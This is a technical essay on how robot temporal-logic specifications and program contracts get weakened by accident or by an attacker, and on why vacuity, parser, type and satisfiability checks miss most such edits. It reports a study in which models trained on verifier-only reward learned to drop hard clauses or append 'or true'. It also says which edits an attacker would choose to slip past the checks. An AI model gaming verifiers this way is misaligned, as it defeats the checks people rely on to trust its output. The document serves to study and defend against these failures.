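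These figures are weak evidence of how often a reviewer would find a missing clause unprompted, because the models' prompt stated that someone had weakened the contract and included eight wrong programs for each task.

Searching without feedback showed no advantage in two other verification languages, Dafny and Lean. In Dafny, the strongest models succeeded almost every time with either method, and a weaker one succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts with feedback and 21 without. In Lean, the models solved 14 of 48 cases with feedback and 12 without. The effect of feedback is therefore established only for the Verus tasks. Regardless of this effect, it follows from the logic alone that a weak contract accepts wrong programs.

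A further experiment is closer to ordinary use because the model was trying to write a correct program. Claude Sonnet 5 made three attempts at each of 16 tasks, the original 12 and four more. Verus accepted 42 of the 48 programs against the weakened contracts. When Agrawal restored the missing requirement, Verus accepted 14. When the model had the full contract from the start, it succeeded 44 times. Some of the programs that failed the restored contract may still have been correct, because Verus can fail to prove a correct program.

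The results for individual tasks suggest that a partly weakened contract can mislead a model more than an empty one. When the edit had relaxed a single clause, 1 of 15 programs met the restored contract, compared with 10 of 21 when it had removed every condition on the output. The prompt also described the task in words and included some test cases. Without output conditions, the model may have relied on the description, whereas a contract that still looked complete may have led it to rely on the description less. But the two groups contain different tasks, and only a few of each, so the difference could also come from the tasks themselves.

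A planner has no such description to rely on, so the result of 14 programs out of 48 does not show how often a planner would stay safe after a clause is deleted.

Agrawal also gave a model witnesses from the search and asked it to repair the contracts. The repaired contracts led to 37 successful programs out of 48 in one run and 39 in another with witnesses that the models had found without feedback. They led to 30 with candidates from the search with feedback.

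### Omission without an attacker

Translators also leave things out by accident, as the language models did in Newcomb and Ochoa's LTL test. The larger studies of omission are again about program contracts.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write Verus contracts for 581 competition problems. They tested each contract on inputs and outputs that it should accept and on others that it should reject. Many of those it should reject came from competitors who had tried to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the contracts right.

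GPT-5.3-Codex wrote contracts that accepted everything they should for 77% of the problems, but only 58% of its contracts also rejected everything they should. While writing, the models could test their contracts on three sample cases, all of which the contract was supposed to accept, so these tests could not reveal a missing condition.

The 19-point gap overstates how many contracts became weaker, because it includes missing preconditions. A precondition is in a negative position, like the condition of an "if", so leaving it out makes the contract stronger. In one problem, the program is given a list of rectangles, all but one of which are guaranteed to share a point, and has to find such a point. Two models left out the guarantee. Without it, some inputs have no such point, so even a correct program would fail verification against a correct postcondition, but the omission doesn't let a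 wrong program through.

Missing postconditions let wrong programs through. In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function that compares two such ratios but never used it in the postcondition, so its contract accepted a 9-by-15 rectangle when the sticks allowed a 1-by-1 square. Kimi K2.6 omitted even more, and its contract accepted sticks of length 12 when the list contained only lengths 1 and 10,000. Someone skimming GPT-5.3-Codex's file would see the comparison and might assume that the contract enforced it. The same thing can happen in temporal logic if a file defines a formula called "avoid_zone" but leaves it out of the final conjunction.

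These omissions often occur on problems the model can solve. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong contract. When they had the model judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of 191 wrong ones.

Training can also teach a model to leave clauses out. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on whether the specification parsed and the verifier accepted it, the models learned to omit the clauses that were hard to prove. The verifier accepted 85.2% of the specifications from a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 30.7% were at least as strong as the reference. Adding a reward for matching the reference's strength lowered the first figure to 75.0% and raised the second to 44.7%.

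One of their programs searches a grid for a princess. The reference postcondition requires the returned position to be inside the grid and to contain the princess. The model trained only to satisfy the verifier kept a loose limit on the coordinates and left out the requirement that the position contain the princess. Other outputs kept a clause's text but added "or true", which makes the clause always true. In the robot's specification, changing G ¬z to G(¬z ∨ true) would have the same effect as deleting it, though z would still appear in the formula.

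Yan and colleagues also analysed 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the additional reward. They classed 60 as weak, 51 as impossible to verify and 4 as trivial, such as a postcondition of only "true". "Weak" here means that a specification failed the automatic comparison with the reference, and some failed because the comparison itself did not parse, so the 60 are not a count of missing clauses.

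Even their main example of a weak specification is not strictly weaker. A program processes weather readings, and the reference precondition requires every reading to be at least −273.15. The model left out this limit but required humidity and pressure to be at least 0. Omitting the limit strengthens the contract because it then covers more inputs, but the added requirements on humidity and pressure weaken it, so the two contracts are incomparable. The reference is also questionable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it and it allows a humidity of −200.

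## Flipped negations and conditions that never come true

Deleting a clause leaves one of the operator's instructions with no counterpart in the formula. Flipping a negation or changing the condition of an "if" keeps every clause in place, usually with the same propositions, so counting clauses or propositions does not reveal the edit. Whether anyone notices depends on what the planner does with the edited formula.

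### Which negation edits get noticed

Each row of the table adds, drops or moves one negation in the robot's LTL specification. The plan is the one with the fewest steps when no human is near.

| Original clause | Edited clause | Plan returned | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬z | G z | none | the operator, at once |
| G(h → X s) | G(¬h → X s) | none | the operator, at once |
| F d | F ¬d | stand still | the recipient, when no parcel comes |
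| G(h → X s) | G(h → X ¬s) | detour, as before | a person in the robot's way |
| G ¬z | ¬G z | short route | somebody who sees the robot in the zone |

The robot starts outside the zone, so G z is false in state 0 and no plan can satisfy it. G(¬h → X s) requires the robot to stand still from state 1 for as long as it is alone, so it never reaches its destination. F ¬d is true before the robot moves, because the parcel hasn't arrived yet.

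A planning failure protects people only if somebody investigates its cause. An automatic repair program could instead remove the failure by changing G z to F z. The two edits together turn a ban on entering the zone into a requirement that the robot enter it at least once. The short route satisfies the repaired specification, and the detour violates it.

G(h → X ¬s) is harder to notice, because the planner still finds the detour on an empty floor. If a human is near only in state 4, the robot must now be moving in state 5, so it drives past. A monitor that checks the same formula raises an alarm if the robot stops instead. A tester could expose the error by stepping in front of the robot, but might be hurt. A person waiting at the destination would also expose it, because the formula forbids the robot to park beside them.

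Changing G ¬z to ¬G z only moves a symbol, but the result is equivalent to F ¬z, which requires z to be false at least once rather than always, so the planner returns a plan without any sign of an error.

People also misplace negations by accident. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, discuss the requirement that if no grant comes one cycle after a request, none may come two cycles after it. A correct formula is G(request → X(¬grant → X ¬grant)). A beginner might put one of the negations in front of the whole "if":

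G ¬(request → X(¬grant → X grant))

Since the "if" condition must now always be false, the formula requires a request at every moment and forbids every grant from state 1 onwards. Any working system would violate it almost immediately, so this is one of the mistakes that people notice.

### Reversed and narrowed conditions

Suppose the robot must sound a beeper (b) whenever it is reversing (r), written as G(r → b). Exchanging the two sides gives G(b → r), which allows the beeper only while the robot is reversing. A robot with its beeper switched off satisfies this formula and can back into people without warning. Exchanging the sides isn't always an error, though, because G(¬b → ¬r), which also negates both sides, is equivalent to the original.

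The same swap in the stopping rule would attract attention because the planner would find no plan. G(X s → h) lets the robot stop only if a human was near one step earlier, so the robot could never park on an empty floor.

Narrowing a condition weakens the rule, so it never causes a planning failure. The earlier edit from h to h ∧ d excused the robot from stopping until it had delivered the parcel. Narrowing h to h ∧ z goes further:

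F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G((h ∧ z) → X s)

The robot never has to stop for anyone, although the last clause looks like a special precaution for the exclusion zone. G ¬z requires the robot to stay out of the zone, so h ∧ z never holds on any trace that satisfies the specification.

### Conditions that cannot hold

A number can have the same effect. Lowering the 1.5 in the robot's STL stopping rule to 0.5 gives:

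G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5) ∧ G[0,60](dist < 0.5 → F[0,2](speed ≤ 0.1))

The condition dist < 0.5 is now the negation of what the first clause requires throughout the run. In any trace that satisfies the first clause, the condition is never true, so the "if" statement always holds, whatever the robot's speed. The whole specification is therefore equivalent to G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5), and the robot may pass people at full speed at a distance of half a metre. Any threshold below 0.5 has the same result.

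The stopping rule also no longer affects the robustness score. At time t, its implication scores at least dist(t) − 0.5, and the first clause already scores the lowest value of dist(t) − 0.5 over the run. If the robot passes somebody at 0.6 metres and never drops below 1 metre per second, its robustness is −0.9 under the original specification. Under the edited one it is +0.1, with or without the stopping rule.

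Engineers write such pairs of requirements by accident. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give an example with a button and an assistance function. The first requirement is that if someone presses the button for more than 5 seconds, the function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds. The second is that nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds. A system can satisfy both, so a consistency check accepts them, but the first requirement never applies in such a system. Post and colleagues suggest deleting the 3-second limit or restricting it to the time before start-up.

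An "if" can also lose its force without help from another clause. In a survey by Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, one requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed v goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote:

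F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100))

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition is false at that moment and the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout those 30 seconds, it stays above 100 for the 20 seconds after second 0, so the formula is also true. Every trace therefore satisfies the formula, including one in which the vehicle never moves, because the respondent used "if" instead of "and".

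### Testing whether part of a formula matters

Hardware engineers ran into this problem when they began to verify circuits automatically. A verifier would confirm that a design satisfied "every request is eventually followed by a grant" even though the design never produced a request. In 1994 Beatty and Bryant named this antecedent failure, after the antecedent, or "if" condition. In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa extended the idea from conditions to other parts of a formula. By their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and would still satisfy it after some part was replaced with any other formula.

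Nobody can try every possible replacement, and there is no need to. Kupferman and Vardi showed that for a part that occurs once, one replacement settles the matter, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, explain. The test uses a model checker and has four steps:

1. Check that the model of the system satisfies the formula.
2. Choose a part. Replace it with "false" if its position is positive and with "true" if its position is negative.
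3. Check the model against the changed formula.
4. If the model satisfies the changed formula too, the part is irrelevant and the original pass was vacuous. If not, the part matters, and the model checker outputs a run that shows why.

By the polarity rule, the replacement in step 2 gives the strongest formula that replacing that part can produce, so any model that satisfies it also satisfies the formulas from all other replacements.

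For the robot, the model has to include its controller and the people who may cross its path. In G(h → X s), s occurs positively, so the test replaces it with "false". Since "false" never holds at the next step, the clause reduces to G ¬h. If nobody in the model ever comes near the robot, G ¬h holds and the original clause passed vacuously. If somebody does, G ¬h fails, and the model checker outputs a run with a person near the robot. The original clause also holds on that run, so the run shows the robot stopping. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness.

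For the flipped clause G(h → X ¬s), replacing ¬s with "false" gives G ¬h again, so by this test the clause is just as meaningful as the original. But the witness, the run that the test outputs, shows a person near the robot and the robot still moving one step later. An engineer who looks at the witness as well as the verdict could catch the error.

The test is not useful for F ¬z. Because z is in a negative position, the test replaces it with "true", which gives F false. No system satisfies F false, so the test reports that z matters in every model. The same replacement turns the original clause into G false, which no system satisfies either, so the test cannot distinguish the two clauses.

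Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, suggest an extension that strengthens temporal operators as well as replacing parts. If a system satisfies F ¬z, the tool would also try G ¬z and report if the stronger formula passes. This would catch the edit if the robot still avoids the zone. But once a planner has used the edited formula and chosen the short route, G ¬z fails in the model and the tool reports nothing. Vacuity tests detect formulas that are weaker than the system's actual behaviour, and the robot now does no more than the edited formula requires.

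### Parts that occur more than once

Kupferman and Vardi's replacement works for one occurrence at a time, so it can miss cases where several occurrences are irrelevant together. Armoni and colleagues give G(p → p) as the simplest example. The formula is true whatever p means, but replacing only the condition with "true" gives G p, and replacing only the consequence with "false" gives G ¬p. Both may fail, in which case testing each occurrence separately would count each p as relevant.

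They replace all the occurrences with a new proposition x, which the model checker can set to true or false at each step. If the system satisfies the formula however x is set, the part is irrelevant. Replacing h in G(h → F(h ∧ s)), an earlier variant of the stopping rule, gives G(x → F(x ∧ s)). This formula fails if x is true only at a single moment when the robot is moving. So h is irrelevant to this clause only if the robot never moves.

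Armoni and colleagues recommend running both tests, because the joint test can also miss problems. In p ∧ G(q → p), if q never holds in the system, the second p is irrelevant. The joint replacement also changes the first p, which does matter, so the test fails to detect that the second is irrelevant.

They also compared this definition with two others, including Beer and colleagues' replacement by arbitrary formulas. The three definitions agree for parts that occur with only one polarity. For parts with mixed polarity, the result under the other two can change when an engineer adds an unrelated signal to the design. Gurfinkel and Chechik later found that Armoni and colleagues' definition has the same weakness in branching-time logic, and proposed a replacement that is equivalent to it for LTL.

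### How often formulas pass vacuously

The best-known figure comes from Beer and colleagues, quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik, who reported that typically 20% of specifications at IBM passed vacuously during the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's inputs. These claims summarize several years' experience in one laboratory in the 1990s. The 20% figure covers first runs, when errors are most common, and the problem behind a vacuous pass need not be in the formula.

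Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 formulas on 88 models, and 470 passed. By replacing one proposition or constant at a time, they found vacuous passes in 100 formulas, or 17% of all the formulas and 21% of those that passed. The earlier IBM method, which replaces a single part of each formula, applied to only 411 of the 588 and found vacuous passes in 34.

The thorough version found faults that the simpler one missed. One formula for a floating-point multiplier required a valid output whenever the multiplier started with two valid inputs. Of 24 replacements in this formula, 20 still passed. Purandare and Somenzi traced these passes to a missing assignment to an input, a possible overflow in the exponent, and a condition that was unnecessary because the output was always valid. The first two were real bugs in the model or its environment.

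At Intel, Armoni and colleagues found the test most useful when engineers had simplified a design so that the model checker could handle it and removed something important in the process. In one case, a long formula passed only because a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at "false". For the robot, the equivalent would be a verification model with no people in it. The stopping rule would pass whether or not it was written correctly, and the fault would be in the model.

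The time needed to test for vacuity varies a great deal. Purandare and Somenzi's program shares work between a formula and its altered versions, and usually took little longer than an ordinary check. In Armoni and colleagues' processor examples, one property took 737 seconds to prove and a further 11,017 seconds to test for vacuity. Thirteen of the property's 22 altered versions passed.

### Testing a specification without a system

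All these tests start from a system that already satisfies the formula, because whether a part of the formula matters depends on what the system does. For example, G(h → X s) matters in a busy corridor but has no effect in an empty one. A planner, however, receives the specification before there is any behaviour to test.

Checking the finished plan for vacuity is an unreliable way to detect a weakened specification, because a plan is a single trace, and single traces often satisfy sound formulas vacuously. On an empty floor, the detour satisfies the original stopping rule vacuously, even though nothing is wrong with the rule. Fisman and colleagues point out that any single trace satisfying even p ∨ q does so vacuously, because one of the two propositions is enough. Dokhanchi and colleagues do check individual test runs for vacuous passes, which makes sense when the aim is to find out whether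 the tests ever triggered a requirement.

Fisman and colleagues therefore define vacuity for the specification alone. A specification is inherently vacuous if making some part as demanding as possible gives an equivalent specification. They also considered a second definition, that every system that satisfies the specification satisfies it vacuously, and proved that the two definitions coincide. Their first example is:

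G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

A grant must always follow eventually, whether or not the system is busy. The specification is equivalent to GF grant, and "busy" is irrelevant.

The test compares the specification φ with φ′, the version with the replaced part. Since φ′ is at least as strong as φ, the two are equivalent unless some trace satisfies φ and violates φ′, so a solver checks whether φ ∧ ¬φ′ is satisfiable. In the worst case, this is no harder than checking whether φ is satisfiable.

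Replacing s with "false" in the specification with the narrowed stopping rule, F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G((h ∧ z) → X s), turns the last clause into G ¬(h ∧ z). A trace that satisfies the first version but violates the second would need a moment when h and z both hold, which G ¬z forbids. Since no such trace exists, s is irrelevant and the test reports the edit.

Fisman and colleagues also use the opposite replacement, which makes a part as permissive as possible. This finds redundant clauses, because replacing one with "true" changes nothing. They cite earlier work on the specification of a real hardware block, in which 9 of a set of 17 formulas were redundant. The two replacements find different faults. The permissive one shows that F grant adds nothing to F grant ∧ X grant, but only the demanding one shows that X grant adds nothing to F grant ∨ X grant.

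The permissive replacement can even reveal a lost negation. A specification might contain one rule for p and another for ¬p, with a shared requirement a:

(p → (a ∧ b)) ∧ (¬p → (a ∧ c))

If a typing error removes the negation, both rules apply only when p holds. The second a is then redundant, and the test reports it. The test catches this error only because both rules require a. Removing the negation from (p → b) ∧ (¬p → c) makes nothing redundant, so the test misses the error.

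Dokhanchi and colleagues explain that STL needs an extra step before the test. Solvers for temporal logic treat every predicate as an independent proposition, so they would allow a trace on which speed > 100 is true and speed > 80 is false. For the robot, such a solver would allow dist ≥ 0.5 and dist < 0.5 at the same moment and report that the stopping rule still matters. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore first replace overlapping predicates with ones that exclude each other. If the edited threshold is 0.4, the distances fall into three ranges: below 0.4, from 0.4 up to 0.5, and 0.5 or more. The solver can then detect that the first clause rules out the condition of the second. Their method covers formulas built from "always" and "eventually" with time limits, but not "until".

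Post and colleagues instead turn each requirement into an automaton that tracks how close a run has come to violating it, and run all the automata in parallel. In the button example, the 3-second limit stops the clock before it reaches 5 seconds, so the combined automaton can never reach the states in which the assistance function becomes due. They applied the method to more than 200 requirements for ten vehicle components at Bosch and found no vacuities in eight components and one in another. The method could not handle the tenth. This rate is far lower than IBM's, but a requirement counted only if it was vacuous in every possible system, whereas an IBM formula had to be vacuous in only one. Post and colleagues also think manual reviews remove most vacuities.

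### Results for the robot's edits

The table applies both kinds of test to edits of the robot's rules, assuming that the model contains people and a controller that satisfies the edited specification but nothing stricter.

| Edit | Test with a model | Test on the specification alone |
|---|---|---|
| stopping rule: h becomes h ∧ z | found | found |
| stopping rule: 1.5 becomes 0.5 | found | found, if the solver links the predicates |
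| stopping rule: 1.5 becomes 0.6 | missed | missed |
| stopping rule: h becomes h ∧ d | missed | missed |
| stopping rule: X s becomes X ¬s | missed | missed |
| beeper rule: r → b becomes b → r | found if the robot never beeps | missed |
| zone rule: G ¬z becomes F ¬z | missed | missed |
| zone rule deleted | missed | missed |

The tests find conditions that never hold but miss conditions that hold too rarely. At a threshold of 0.6, the stopping rule still applies between 50 and 60 centimetres, so it isn't vacuous, but a person would hardly notice the difference. An attacker who knew about the test would choose 0.6. The tests also miss the narrowing to h ∧ d, because people can still come near after the delivery.

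A test can detect F ¬z if it takes the robot's starting position into account. When ¬z holds in state 0, F ¬z follows from it and adds nothing to the specification. Fisman and colleagues mention an industrial project that checked whether a specification's assumptions already imply its guarantees. Such a check would report F ¬z if the assumptions included the starting position. If they also included ¬h in state 0, it would report (G h) → X s and F(h → X s), the two versions with a misplaced or weakened "always". It would miss GF ¬z and FG ¬z, since starting outside the zone does not imply returning there later.

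Fisman and colleagues offer a more aggressive setting, which reports any part of a specification that a designer could tighten without making the whole impossible to implement. For G(request → F(grant₁ ∨ grant₂)), it reports that the formula could require one particular grant instead of allowing either, and the designer may realise that she wanted both. This would catch an "and" changed to an "or". But it would also report an intended "or" whenever a system could always choose the same option, so it works better as an aid for a designer who is still thinking about the requirements than as an automatic filter.

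### Harmless reports

Many vacuity reports do not point to an error. Purandare and Somenzi give an example from the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which neighbours at a round table share chopsticks. One formula forbids a philosopher from holding the right chopstick, alone or with the left one, while the neighbour holds the same chopstick. Because the model stores a separate variable for each hand, a shorter formula would have the same meaning, and the test reports several parts of the original as irrelevant. Purandare and Somenzi accept such reports as noise.

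Fisman and colleagues advise against simplifying every formula that the test reports. Engineers may write identical rules for two operating modes because they expect the rules to diverge later.

In *Temporal Antecedent Failure*, Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah (2007) respond to this problem by narrowing the definition of vacuity. They note that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. They return to the original idea of a condition that never comes true, and extend it to conditions that describe a sequence of events over time. In *Vacuity in practice*, a later paper on the same method, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) derive the result from the automaton that the model checker already builds for the formula, so the extra running time is negligible. The tool also gives the reason for the vacuity. In their experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem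 in the model, the environment or the property.

For the robot, the narrower test keeps the most useful results. It would report both versions of the stopping rule whose condition never holds, and it would drop complaints about clumsy but equivalent wording. Whether the word "always" carries over from hardware to safety rules is doubtful, because some safety rules describe what to do after another rule has failed. The operator in an earlier example wanted the robot to stay out of the exclusion zone, but also to sound its beeper if it was ever inside:

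F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G(h → X s) ∧ G(z → b)

In any system that obeys G ¬z, the condition of the beeper rule never comes true. A vacuity test therefore flags the rule as vacuous, with or without a model, even though the operator meant every clause. The rule is still useful in a monitor that checks the clauses separately, because the monitor can report a robot that enters the zone silently. The test flags the stopping rule with the condition h ∧ z in the same way, so the operator has to know which rules are meant as a fallback.

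Deleting G ¬z from this specification removes the report, so the weakened version passes a vacuity test that the correct version failed. Because the robot can now enter the zone, the beeper rule can apply again, and every remaining part of the specification affects the result. The planner returns the short route, with the beeper sounding in states 3 and 4.

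## Why syntax, type and satisfiability checks accept the edited formula

Vacuity tests need a solver or a model checker, and somebody has to interpret their reports. Simpler checks can run automatically on every formula. A parser tests whether the formula fits the grammar, a type checker tests whether each operator has the right kind of input, and a satisfiability solver tests whether at least one trace makes the formula true. Even when well built, these checks accept almost all the edits described so far.

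### What the grammar allows

In LTL, every proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ, X φ, F φ, G φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ, φ → ψ and φ U ψ. The grammar rules for F and G differ only in the operator symbol, so a parser that accepts G ¬z also accepts F ¬z.

The robot's specification, F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G(h → X s), contains 12 symbols, not counting brackets: five one-place operators, three two-place operators and four propositions. The grammar has four one-place operators and four two-place ones, so each of the 12 symbols has three possible substitutes of its own kind. The parser accepts all 36 resulting one-symbol edits. On an empty floor, three of them make the planner return the short route by changing G ¬z to F ¬z, X ¬z or G ¬h.

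Some translators guarantee grammatical output by applying the grammar as they build the formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fills in the formula's tree from the root down. At each open position, a small model picks an operator or a proposition. A one-place operator opens one new position below it, a two-place operator opens two, and a proposition opens none. At a fixed maximum depth, the model can pick only propositions, so it always completes the tree.

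One of their example instructions requires a robot, from any moment when it is at street 5, to keep clear of parking lot 2 until it arrives at house 4. The correct formula is:

G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

If the model picked F at the root and made the same choices everywhere else, the formula would still be well-formed. The robot could then satisfy the whole instruction by being somewhere other than street 5 at just one moment.

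### Types, units and ranges

In LTL, a type checker catches almost nothing that the parser misses, because every proposition and formula is Boolean (true or false). In STL, a signal and its threshold must both be real numbers, and a time window must be a pair of numbers with the smaller one first. A type checker would therefore reject "speed ≤ true" and F[2,0], but it would accept a change from 0.5 to 0.05 or from [0,2] to [0,20].

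A type checker also accepts the wrong proposition if its name exists. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), English, Walker and colleagues tested translators on synthetic instructions for a warehouse robot, a rescue robot and a traffic-light controller. The best one, NL2TL, got every formula right when the propositions were placeholders such as "prop_1". When the propositions also had to match conditions in the system's environment, its accuracy fell to 60.1% for the traffic lights, 54.4% for the rescue robot and 46.2% for the warehouse robot. *GinSign* (2025) reports a larger drop for another translator, Lang2LTL, from 100% to 38.8% on warehouse instructions.

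Richer types catch some of these mistakes. In the warehouse, the action "deliver" takes an item and a location, so a checker that knows this can reject deliver(loading_dock, bench), where the arguments are swapped. But it must accept delivery of the bench to the wrong location, because that argument still has the right type. The translator in *GinSign*, which links propositions to a declared signature of the system, reached 95.0% on the warehouse instructions. That signature describes the robot's world and can't be reconstructed from the formula.

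Units and permitted ranges also bring in outside knowledge. If an engineer declares that dist is in metres, a unit checker can reject a threshold in feet or metres per second, but it still accepts 0.05 metres. If the engineer also requires thresholds on dist to lie between 0.4 and 2 metres, a range checker rejects 0.05 but accepts changing 1.5 to 0.6. That edit lets the robot keep its speed until a person is 60 centimetres away. Rejecting it requires a separate range for the stopping rule, such as 1.2 to 2 metres. As the ranges narrow, they come closer to duplicating the requirement.

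### The same formula for two requirements

A weakened formula is usually a correct translation of a different requirement that someone could reasonably have. Each formula in the table is an edited version of one of the robot's rules.

| Edited formula | Requirement that it translates correctly |
|---|---|
| F ¬z | A robot that starts inside the zone must come out at some point. |
| G(h → F s) | Whenever a customer is near, stop sooner or later. |
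| F[0,20](speed ≤ 0.1) | Slow to 0.1 metres per second within 20 seconds. |
| G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.05) | Do not touch the person you are handing tools to. |
| F d ∧ G(h → X s) | Deliver the parcel and stop for people, in a building with no exclusion zone. |

If a check receives only the formula and accepts every correct translation of a legitimate requirement, it must also accept an edited formula that matches one of those translations. For example, "Slow down within 20 seconds" is a legitimate requirement for a heavy vehicle, so the check accepts F[0,20](speed ≤ 0.1). Changing the 2 in the delivery robot's rule to 20 produces the same string, so the check accepts the edited rule too.

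No check that uses only the formula can distinguish a weakened specification from a legitimate requirement with the same formula. To catch the weakened one, a check must either reject some legitimate requirements too or take a second input, such as the written requirement, the previous version of the formula or an independently written rule.

Schön and colleagues call a translator complete for a set of formulas if it can output an equivalent of each one. A translator that is complete for a set containing both the 2-second and the 20-second rule must be able to output either, so its design also cannot determine which one the user wanted.

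A check could also use the fact that some formulas are much more plausible than others. Few operators want only that a robot be outside an exclusion zone at some point, so a check could reject F ¬z in a delivery robot's specification and nearly always be right. Schön and colleagues describe another translator that works somewhat like this. It asks a fixed list of questions about the instruction and fills in ready-made patterns, such as F for a place to visit and G ¬ for a place to avoid. If the list contains only those two patterns, the translator cannot output F ¬z.

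That helps against changes of operator, but the list again relies on outside knowledge from an expert who knows the system, and it doesn't prevent omissions. If the model outputs "no" when asked whether the instruction names a place to avoid, the translator leaves out G ¬z and joins the remaining patterns with "and". The result is an ordinary specification. An attacker can also deliberately choose a weakening that leaves the specification looking ordinary.

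### Weakening keeps a formula satisfiable

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. If B is weaker than A, then by definition every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. So if A is satisfiable, B is too.

The proof still holds if we consider only traces that are possible on the robot's map. Any plan that satisfies the original specification also satisfies every weakened version, so a planner that found a plan before the edit will find one afterwards. A failure to find a plan can therefore reveal an edit that made the specification stronger or incomparable, but not one that only weakened it.

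A satisfiability solver without access to the map rejects only two of the 36 one-symbol edits to the robot's specification. One changes F d to F z, which contradicts G ¬z, and the other changes G ¬z to G ¬d, which contradicts F d. The solver accepts G z, which results from deleting the negation in G ¬z, because some traces that stay inside the zone forever satisfy the whole edited specification. Only the planner, which takes into account that the robot starts outside the zone, would find the problem.

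*LTLGuard* provides a case in which a weakening made a conflict disappear. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, built a translator that checks sets of requirements for consistency. They gave it three requirements that cannot all hold: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The tool wrote:

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

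The solver correctly reported that no trace satisfies all the requirements. When the middle requirement was reworded as "no request shall be granted", the tool mistranslated it as G ¬request. That formula contradicts F request, so the solver still reported a conflict, which exposed the translation error.

When they reworded it again as "requests are never granted", one version of the tool translated all three requirements correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". A trace that satisfies any one of the three now satisfies the whole formula, so a solver finds the formula consistent even though the requirements conflict. The mistake that made the specification too strong showed up, but this one, which made it far too weak, did not.

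### Weakening keeps a guarantee enforceable

A stricter test checks whether the robot can guarantee the formula whatever people do. A strategy is a rule that chooses the robot's next action from what has happened so far. It enforces A if every trace that can result, however people move, satisfies A. If B is weaker than A, each of those traces also satisfies B, so the same strategy enforces B. A tool that checks whether such a strategy exists will therefore accept the weakened guarantee if it accepted the original.

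The robot cannot guarantee its original specification without an assumption about people, because somebody could stand next to it forever. An engineer might add the assumption that the robot is alone again and again, GF ¬h:

GF ¬h → (F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G(h → X s))

A strategy that follows the detour, pausing one step after each moment when a human is near, enforces this formula. It still enforces the formula after G ¬z becomes F ¬z. But the proof shows only that the old strategy remains acceptable, and a planner that minimises steps will now choose a different one that crosses the zone.

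An edit to the assumption can do even more damage. The assumption is in a negative position, so strengthening it to G ¬h ("nobody ever comes near") weakens the whole formula. Once a human comes near, the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to obey any of its three instructions. The old strategy also enforces this version, so the tool still returns "yes".

### The only weakening these checks can catch

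The weakest formula is a tautology, which every trace satisfies. A solver can detect one by checking that its negation is unsatisfiable. Tools often combine this check with the satisfiability check and classify a formula as non-trivial if some traces satisfy it and others do not.

Weakening a formula step by step eventually produces a tautology, and the non-triviality test detects only that last step. The formula F ¬z passes the test because it still forbids traces that stay inside the zone throughout.

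A tautology check can also give different results for a single clause and for the whole specification. If somebody changes G ¬z to G(¬z ∨ true), the clause becomes a tautology, and a check of each clause detects it. A check of the whole specification does not, because the specification still forbids traces in which the parcel never arrives. Neither check detects a deleted clause. None of the 36 one-symbol edits produces a tautology, in a single clause or in the whole specification.

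### How many errors the filters caught in NeuroNL2LTL

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured how these checks perform on unintentional translation errors. In their translator, a 3-billion-parameter language model receives each requirement with a definition of each proposition, and rewrites the requirement in a rigid form of English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q". A parser then converts the sentence into LTL, and a solver rejects the formula if it is a contradiction or a tautology. If either step fails, a repair program tries to fix the formula with as few changes as possible.

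The system was trained and tested on a collection of 218,871 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and robotics. In the test set, 93.7% of outputs were syntactically correct. Of those, 96.8% were satisfiable, and 95.4% of the satisfiable ones were not tautologies. Only 27.8% of all outputs were equivalent to the reference formula.

| Kind of wrong output | Share of errors | Caught | Can it be weaker than the reference? |
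|---|---|---|---|
| does not parse | 8.7% | yes | no, it is not a formula |
| contradiction | 12.3% | yes | no |
| tautology | 7.4% | yes | yes |
| satisfiable, not a tautology, but wrong | 71.6% | no | sometimes |

The filters caught 28.4% of the errors and let 71.6% through. The last column follows from the proofs above. A contradiction cannot be weaker than a satisfiable reference, so the only weakenings among the caught errors are tautologies, 7.4% of the total. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for how many outputs passed every check. One set implies about 86% and the other about 80%, and Quansah and Bonnah do not explain the difference. With either figure, about two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

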